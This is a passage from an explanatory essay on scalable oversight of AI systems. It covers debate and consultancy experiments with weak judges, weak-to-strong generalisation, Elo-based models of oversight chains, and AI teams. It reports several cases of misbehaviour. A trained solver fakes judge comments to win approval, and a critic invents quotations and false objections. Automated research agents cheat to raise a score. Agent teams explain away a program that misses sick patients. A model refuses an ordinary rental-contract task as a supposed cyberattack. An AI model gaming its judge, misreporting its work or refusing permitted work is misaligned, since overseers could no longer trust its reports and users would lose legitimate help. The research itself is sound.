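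An AI with moral status wouldn't necessarily have the right to supervise itself. Developers might have to avoid causing it needless distress and store old models instead of deleting them, which would also let them correct a possible mistake. Parents owe small children a great deal and still make decisions for them, but they do so because children can't yet judge well. That reason doesn't apply to a system more capable than its supervisors. The remaining reason to supervise such a system is that nobody can yet verify what it values, and this reason would no longer hold if somebody found a way to do so.

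## Experiments with weak judges

A person's veto over an AI system is only as useful as her judgment, so the case for human supervision depends partly on how much debate or critique improves that judgment. Researchers need to measure this before AI systems surpass every expert, because after that nobody could check the results. They therefore test judges who are weaker than the AI, using questions that somebody else can answer.

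### Stand-ins for an outmatched supervisor

In the sandwiching experiments that Bowman and colleagues favoured, the model knows more than the non-experts who supervise it but less than the experts who grade the result. The non-experts try to match the experts without their help. Bowman and colleagues used exam and reading-comprehension questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. They found that people who chatted with a model did better than the model alone or people without it.

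Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the results on the exam questions. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, so many participants may have just given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't.

Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers on a four-choice exam and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%. If a model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, trusting it whenever she is unsure raises her score to 30% + 0.7 × 65% = 75.5%. She beats the model by 10.5 points without evaluating any arguments. If the model is right 98% of the time, the same strategy puts her only 0.6 points above it, and she accepts every mistake it makes on questions she can't answer.

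Sandwiching also works only while some experts still outperform the model. Other researchers weaken the judge by hiding information, such as the text a question is about. This creates a difference in knowledge but not in reasoning ability, since the judge could answer the question if she had the text. A third approach uses a weaker AI model as the judge, which is cheap enough for thousands of trials. But a weaker model's mistakes may not resemble a person's, and it often has much the same design and training data as the model it judges.

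In most of these experiments, the model also defends a wrong answer only because researchers instruct it to. Companies train their models to be honest, so these models may be worse at lying than a model with its own reasons to deceive.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment to show debate helping people on a realistic task. The 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, but lost points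 for every extra round.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, the consultant, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed this protocol, consultancy, as a worst case of training from human approval, in which the rater hears one persuasive side and can't tell whether it is true.

Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate did no better than consultancy.

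In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. The 21 human judges had passed a training and test phase.

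| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% or more | about 93% |

The figure for people who read the whole story comes from an earlier study, so it is only a rough upper bound. Still, people who had never seen the story judged almost as well as those who had read it.

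Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The consultancy result resembles one from Wen and colleagues, who trained models on human approval and found that raters began accepting more wrong answers. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can argue for the correct answer.

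### When the judge can see everything

These models are now several generations old, and the experiments favoured debate because the judge had not read the story and the debaters could show her quotes from it that they could not forge. Suppose the question is why a spaceship's captain turned back. One debater blames a mutiny, and the other quotes the sentence the judge needs, in which the captain reads the fuel gauge. In the 2018 digit experiment, the players likewise revealed real pixels. If the judge has already read the story, the debaters have no new evidence to give her and can only help her reason about it.

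Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The judge could not see a text that the debaters could read in three of the tasks, but had all the material in the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

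Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge answering alone is a more demanding baseline. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone, though giving the judge the text worked better still.

On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the weakest judge did better alone than with a debate. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain was small enough that it could have been chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone, though the debaters were only as strong as it was. Debate therefore helped most when it supplied evidence that the judge lacked, which is easier than making up for weak reasoning.

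Kenton and colleagues also tested AIs that defended the answer they believed, as they normally would in use. The AI's answer was correct 84% to 88% of the time on the text tasks. Judges mostly accepted a consultant's answer whether or not it was right. When they saw a debate instead, they caught many more of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks was higher with the consultant. Debate might still be better for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

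### Measuring whether a protocol favours the truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who believes everything will score well as long as the AI is usually honest. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would be over 90% accurate but would give it no reason to be honest.

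They propose the agent score difference, which compares the AI's reward for arguing for the truth with its reward for arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability she gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one instead. If she believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference log p(true) − log p(false) is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. If she always believes the AI, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. A negative difference means that the AI does better by lying.

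The two probabilities describe separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. They do when two copies of the same model debate and write their statements at the same time, because the judge then reads the same transcript whichever copy is honest. If she assigns 70% probability to the true answer after such a debate, the difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

In a small trial of 100 problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate had the highest average difference. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the AI for agreeing with the judge's initial view. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

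An average can hide the questions that matter most, though. If the difference is +0.3 on 90 questions and −0.5 on the other 10, the average is +0.22, but a model that can tell the two kinds apart would still learn to lie on those 10. Like most debate experiments, the measure also relies on current models lying competently when told to.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

In the consultancy experiments, a judge had no reason to expect the AI to be right. Real supervisors usually know the AI's conclusion and that it is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues recreated the real supervisors' situation in two studies, and told participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions, each with two possible answers, covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered about 75% of the questions correctly.

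In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after questioning the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate, but this gave no significant benefit overall. In an exploratory analysis, however, those who had read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

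The second study gave people better conditions, paying 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreeing with GPT-4 every time would have given a score of 75%.

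After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Some growth in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and if the answer is wrong, one of the ten is false. A person who checks three claims at random will miss the false one in 70% of wrong answers. If she started 75% confident that the answer was right and all three claims are true, she should now be 81% confident. But in the other 30% of wrong answers she finds the false claim, and her confidence should fall to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 57%. In the study, average confidence in wrong answers went up, even among participants offered $15 for each correct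 answer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all of them. With only ten people this proves little, but it suggests that a supervisor should sometimes form a view before looking at the AI's.

The researchers tested only simple protocols, and experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". But the results do set a standard for later protocols, which should outperform a person who simply trusts a good model.

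### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used recent models and hid nothing from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison protocol, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This was a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy because no model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

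The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For wrong solutions, the score combines the share of the judge's rejections that were correct with the share of wrong solutions the judge rejected, so a judge can't score highly by approving everything. They also read a sample of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

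| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

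The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. So debate can fail even if the field's central hope, that checking is easier than producing, is true. In the three successful pairs, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge examined the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the objections without testing them. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the critic's advantage, the judge's scrutiny or general ability explains the difference.

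*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a less technical account of the experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. In one problem, the program had to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. The judge tried the sample cases and approved it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other node hangs directly from the root. For n = 3 the minimum is therefore 5, but the program would accept s = 3. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

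In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge made a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, although the program contained no such rule, and confidently approved the program.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later exchanges made no measurable difference in the successful pairs, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. In the large Qwen pair, a second consultant giving an independent defence like the proposer's didn't make up for the lack of a critic, and brought only a small and uncertain gain.

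The two conditions may become harder to meet together as AI improves. A much stronger critic will easily know more than its judge, but the judge will find the critic's objections harder to check.

### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. It involved 507 people and ten scientific or technological topics that most of them knew little about. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, such as the false belief that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. Before and after the debate, each judge chose between two statements about that claim.

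With debate, the share of judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The rise for debate is statistically significant, but it exaggerates how much debate helped because the group started below 50%. Random guessing after the debate would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The final 57.6% is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' study, where judges could rely on genuine quotations from the story. The judges in this experiment had to choose between two fluent accounts of a subject they didn't know.

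Pooling the judges' answers and giving more weight to confident ones helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave it up more often when they were wrong. Seven judges drawn from a pool of five models became more accurate by discussing a case, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not. That fits the general rule that extra judges help only if they make different mistakes.

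Weak judges may find a cooperative discussion easier to follow than a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but worsened results by about 3% for stronger ones. Debate is appealing in theory because opponents gain nothing by agreeing on a lie, and consultants whose task is to reach agreement lack that protection.

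### Training against a critic

A protocol that helps a judge may stop working once models are trained to win under it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human raters. One Gemini model learned to write solutions and to criticise them, and a smaller Gemini model, kept unchanged, decided whether each solution was correct. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

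Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The solver learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best score on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic closed about 45% of a gap of less than five points. Keeping the solver accurate matters more than this gain in its best score, because without an answer key developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

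The critic also cheated. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers had to cap its criticisms at 150 words, which also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

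In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct solutions accurately in another test. Improving the critic will have a limited effect if the judge can't recognise when the critic is right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, unless the players are restricted, debate training probably leads them to exploit the judge. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised the solver's accuracy but taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

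### Debates that stop after a few turns

Extra rounds made little difference in most of these experiments. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024), and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues all found this, and Elasky and colleagues found the same for messages after the first criticism. In the 2026 training experiment, however, letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was especially weak.

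One explanation is that accuracy decays after a few turns, as Irving described to Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours in June 2026. People, by contrast, can debate for hours and make hundreds of points, so he concludes that current experiments don't yet represent the debates that superintelligent systems would have. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their problems were too simple to need more turns.

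Either way, the experiments mostly support a weaker claim than the theorems make. There is good evidence that a weak judge does better when an independent critic points to a specific flaw and the judge checks it, and some evidence that this continues to work during training, at least in mathematics and with limits on what the critic can write. But the theorems get most of their power from long exchanges that narrow a dispute to one small step. Finding one wrong entry among a million in the company ledger took 20 rounds, while most of the AI debates in these experiments lasted three or fewer.

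## Using each model to supervise a stronger one

Debate and critique are ways to improve the supervisor's verdicts. Developers can also accept that the verdicts will contain mistakes and hope that a strong model trained on them makes fewer. If that works, the strong model could supervise a stronger one, which could supervise the next, and people would only have to supervise the first model directly.

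### A student that outperforms its teacher

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a single step of this kind. A small model stood in for human supervisors and a large one for a system that outperforms them. For each task, the researchers:

1. trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly
2. trained the large model on those labels
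3. trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the large model from step 2 does better than the small model that taught it. The researchers measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the result of step 3. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

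A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot from its original training on text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher's labels only have to draw out that knowledge. But the student could also learn to predict the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, it would do that, and the PGR would be 0.

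The students were versions of GPT-4 of various sizes, and training the largest took millions of times as much computing power as training the smallest teachers.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
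| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The last task matters most for RLHF, because a reward model does the same job. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They got much better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The extra reward makes sense if the student disagrees with the teacher because the teacher is mistaken. But suppose people label answers about whether fish farms should stun fish, and the student confidently disagrees. It may know more about fish, or it may just care about them less or more than people do. The reward strengthens its opinion either way, and nobody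 can calculate a PGR to tell which, because the ceiling requires correct answers that nobody has.

The experiment also differs from the future problem in two ways that probably made it easier. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so it could start imitating human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 started imitating a small model's. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well. Superhuman knowledge won't appear in human text in the same way, so it may be harder to draw out.

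### Which mistakes the student copies

The larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the smaller ones. But when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit those mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but identifying that moment would have required the correct answers.

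A student copies some kinds of teacher mistakes more than others. Suppose one teacher marks 20% of answers wrongly at random, and another marks only 10% wrongly, always because it accepts long answers. The student can't predict the first teacher's mistakes, so it mostly learns what correct answers have in common. It can easily learn to favour length, so it picks up the second teacher's mistakes. The more accurate teacher may therefore produce the worse student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified kind of student. If developers combine several teachers and weight each one only by its own error, the student's error can be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best weighting.

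Disagreement between student and teacher can be a good or a bad sign. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a formula that shows why. Let W be the teacher's average squared error, S the student's, and D the average squared difference between their answers. Then

S = W − D − 2ε

where ε is negative if the student tends to depart from the teacher in the wrong direction. With W at 0.20 and D at 0.08, the student's error is 0.12 if ε is zero, but it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, for a related measure of error and under certain assumptions, that the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Without such assumptions, the same disagreement might mean that the student is much worse than its teacher.

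Osooli and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the teacher's blind spots. Their models compared pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. The researchers counted the cases where the student had less than 25% confidence in the preferred answer while the teacher had between 25% and 75%. Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, these cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's mistakes. The highest figure came from using reinforcement learning for both teacher and student on one dataset. The same method gave 7.3% on the other dataset.

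The paper calls these cases "deception", but the measure detects only confident mistakes, not intent. The share of these cases was higher when the student's confidence varied more. That variation might serve as a warning sign, but eight results from one family of models are too few to rely on. These mistakes are the easier kind to deal with, because developers could send the examples on which the teacher is unsure to a better judge. The measure leaves out cases where teacher and student are both confidently wrong, which give no warning. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confident mistakes by the teacher can completely destabilise the student's learning when the student meets examples unlike those in training.

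### Helping the teacher

Since the student inherits some of the teacher's mistakes, developers could use debate to improve the teacher. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a strong model debate each question for three turns. They trained four small models on the correct answers, giving each its own set of debate transcripts to read. They then averaged the small models' predictions and used the results as labels to train the strong model.

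| Task | Teacher without debate | Student without debate | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR without and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44, 0.77 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51, 0.69 |
| Everyday reasoning | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30, 0.57 |
| Which answer people prefer | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35, 0.70 |

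Debate raised the PGR on every task, but a large rise in PGR can reflect a small gain in accuracy. The teacher had half as many parameters as the student, so there were at most four points of accuracy to recover, and an improvement of about one point moved the PGR from 0.44 to 0.77. On the last task, the student's PGR of 0.70 was a large share of a very small gap, because even the model trained on correct answers did barely better than chance.

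In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answer instead of providing labels, and the strong model tries again. On a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that solved 40% by itself helped a model that solved 72% to reach 75%, a gain of two problems. On a test of following instructions, the strong model went from 62% to 72%. However, it still reached 68% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, where they could find any. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a second try. When Jin and colleagues trained the strong model on the critiques, they kept only those that led to a correct answer, so the method still needs an answer key.

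### AI agents that improve the score

A computer can calculate PGR, so AI agents can try to raise it without supervision. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days adapting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small models on chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days inventing and testing their own methods, at a cost of about $18,000. The best of these methods reached 0.97.

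That method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on code, with 0.47. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method there, with a simple way of scoring, so the failure may not be fundamental. Anthropic also says the agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they work with.

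Some of the agents tried to cheat. On the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a task about judging whether code was correct, another realised that it could run the code. Anthropic's researchers understood these shortcuts, so they were able to catch the entries and disqualify them, but they expect that future agents' ideas may be much harder to check.

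### Oversight as a game with ratings

Burns and colleagues also tried putting two models of intermediate size between a small teacher and the largest student, training each model after the teacher on the labels of the one before. This helped on chess, where training the largest student directly on the small teacher's labels had worked badly. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

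In nested oversight, developers would repeat the step for as long as models keep improving. Engels and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would succeed by treating each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger adversary that tries to get past it. They gave every model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, the overseer wins with probability

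1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins one game in 11.

A model's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability, which the researchers measured using ratings from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill to level off at both low and high general ability. Below some level, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays perfectly, as happens quickly in noughts and crosses. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this curve.

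In debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the adversaries. Stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters had about the same rating as weaker ones, because each faced an equally strong opponent. This suggests that a judge might keep up with more persuasive debaters. On one of the four sets of questions, though, stronger judges hardly did better than weaker ones.

The researchers then predicted how often a chain would succeed if the final adversary was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They got 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for a game about finding flaws hidden in code, and 13.5% and 9.4% for two other games. Debate's rate is the highest, but it is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

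### How many steps to take

These predictions use the best number of steps for each game. Taking more steps makes each one easier, because the two models are closer in ability, but it also creates more chances to fail. If skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability in both roles, the chance that every one of n steps succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − B)/400))]^n

Here G is the total gap in general ability, and B is the overseer's advantage when both players have equal general ability. Suppose G is 800 points and B is 400.

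| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 6 | 133 | 82% | 31% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best, and they still fail two times out of three. Without an advantage, the overseer would lose more than half its games however small the gap, so adding steps would only lower the chance of success, which would be 1% with one step. With an advantage of 800 points, five steps would succeed 88% of the time. Designing a game that favours the overseer therefore matters more than choosing the right number of steps.

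Extra ability can also help the overseer and the adversary by different amounts. It helped the overseer more in debate, so the best number of steps grew with the capability gap. In the code game, the adversary benefited more, and a single step was again best in the researchers' model once the gap was large enough.

This assumes that a model which has lost to its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next one. Engels and colleagues measured only single games, in which models were instructed to misbehave, and calculated how a chain of oversight would perform. They also point out that the steps in a real chain may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink.

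### When the steps share a blind spot

Multiplying each step's chance of success gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds only if failures at different steps are independent. Five independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

If every overseer misses the same 10% of cases, the chain succeeds in the other 90%, up from 59% when their mistakes are independent. But shared blind spots also remove most of the benefit of adding checks. Suppose two overseers examine each model, and a step fails only if both miss the problem. If all their mistakes are independent, each step fails 1% of the time and the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If the two overseers at each step have identical blind spots but the steps are otherwise independent, the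 second overseer adds nothing and the chain still succeeds 59% of the time.

The 90% may also be wrong, because a grader with the overseer's blind spot will count some failures as successes. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the grader misses half of the failures, developers will measure 90%. They will expect the chain to work 59% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

The models in a chain are likely to share blind spots when they come from one company and have similar architectures and training data. Using models from different companies would help, though they have all learned from much of the same text.

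### Models that supervise their own successors

In company plans, the overseer may be an earlier version of the model in training or even the same version. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this is why the character developers give a model matters so much. The stronger models become, the more of the supervision they do, so a model's idea of good behaviour affects how it judges its successors. Developers have to start with weaker models and use each one to help supervise a stronger model that doesn't exist yet. If they already had a perfect superintelligent model, they could have it supervise its own training from the beginning, and that might work even with today's methods.

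Companies disagree about what character their models should have. Irving describes Anthropic as relying mainly on virtues and explanations, with a few firm rules, and OpenAI as using many more rules and putting more weight on deferring to people. A model that relies on its own sense of right and wrong could pass any mistake in it on to its successor. Deferring to people avoids this only as long as they can tell whether the successor is behaving well.

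Irving hopes that good character is a stable state that pulls later models towards it. A toy calculation shows how the same training method can lead to different results depending on the starting point. Let d be the distance between a model's values and the ones its developers intended. Suppose that each round of training halves the distance inherited from the previous model and adds one unit of new error. Starting from 0, d goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and never goes above 2. But suppose that a supervisor more than 3 units away approves of its own faults, so that the inherited distance grows by a fifth instead of halving. Starting from 4, d goes to 5.8, 8.0 and 10.6, and keeps growing.

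Irving also considers a worse possibility, in which the method has no good stable state and ends badly wherever it starts. He thinks any of these possibilities could be true. He says developers would fail if they had to hit a very precise target, so he hopes that models helping to train models will correct enough of each other's errors.

The main reason for optimism is that a model's traits seem to come in groups. Researchers have found that models trained to write insecure code also praise dictators, and that training a model on some good behaviours can encourage others. If these groupings survive further training, a good character might carry over to much stronger models. Irving and Amodei disagreed about this around 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to still behave well when scaled up. Irving thought that going past human level might change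 too much, since all the training data comes from below that level.

Irving has seen small cases of good behaviour failing to carry over to new tasks. At DeepMind, he worked on a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Today's models are far more capable, but Irving says Claude Fable recently refused to help him with a rental contract because it mistook the request for something like a cyberattack.

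A stable state may still be a bad one because, as with amplification's argument by induction, a chain of models that preserves values perfectly also preserves any mistake in the values it started with. The more strongly each model pulls its successor back towards those values, the harder it may be for people to change them later.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

The supervisor in such a chain could easily be a team of agents, since companies increasingly use many copies of a model at once. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as well as one copy of the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

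The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even treating only 27 of the sepsis patients and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. No agent could treat nearly all the sepsis patients and also keep costs low enough, so the agents had to decide how many to miss in order to save money. In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

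Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower when working in teams than when working alone. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. In recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, and the other models lost between 12 and 17. So tests of a single agent don't predict how a team will behave, and neither does a team's good result on another task.

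Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they saw that the program missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher among runs in which agents had tested, noticed and tried to fix problems equally often. The explanation fit the news task less well.

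Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent in most cases. It isn't clear whether it would work for other companies' models, because the researchers tested only Claude.

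They used the single agent's choices as the standard. That is a reasonable way to test whether good behaviour survives in a team, but it doesn't show that the single agent balanced lives and money correctly. A program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score.

This result is a problem for nested oversight. One supervising agent might check a new model's code, another its honesty and a third its behaviour in long tasks. Each could do its job properly without any of them checking whether the model was safe to use. A manager could assign that check to one agent, but the agent would need to be able to do it.

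### Research that people can't check

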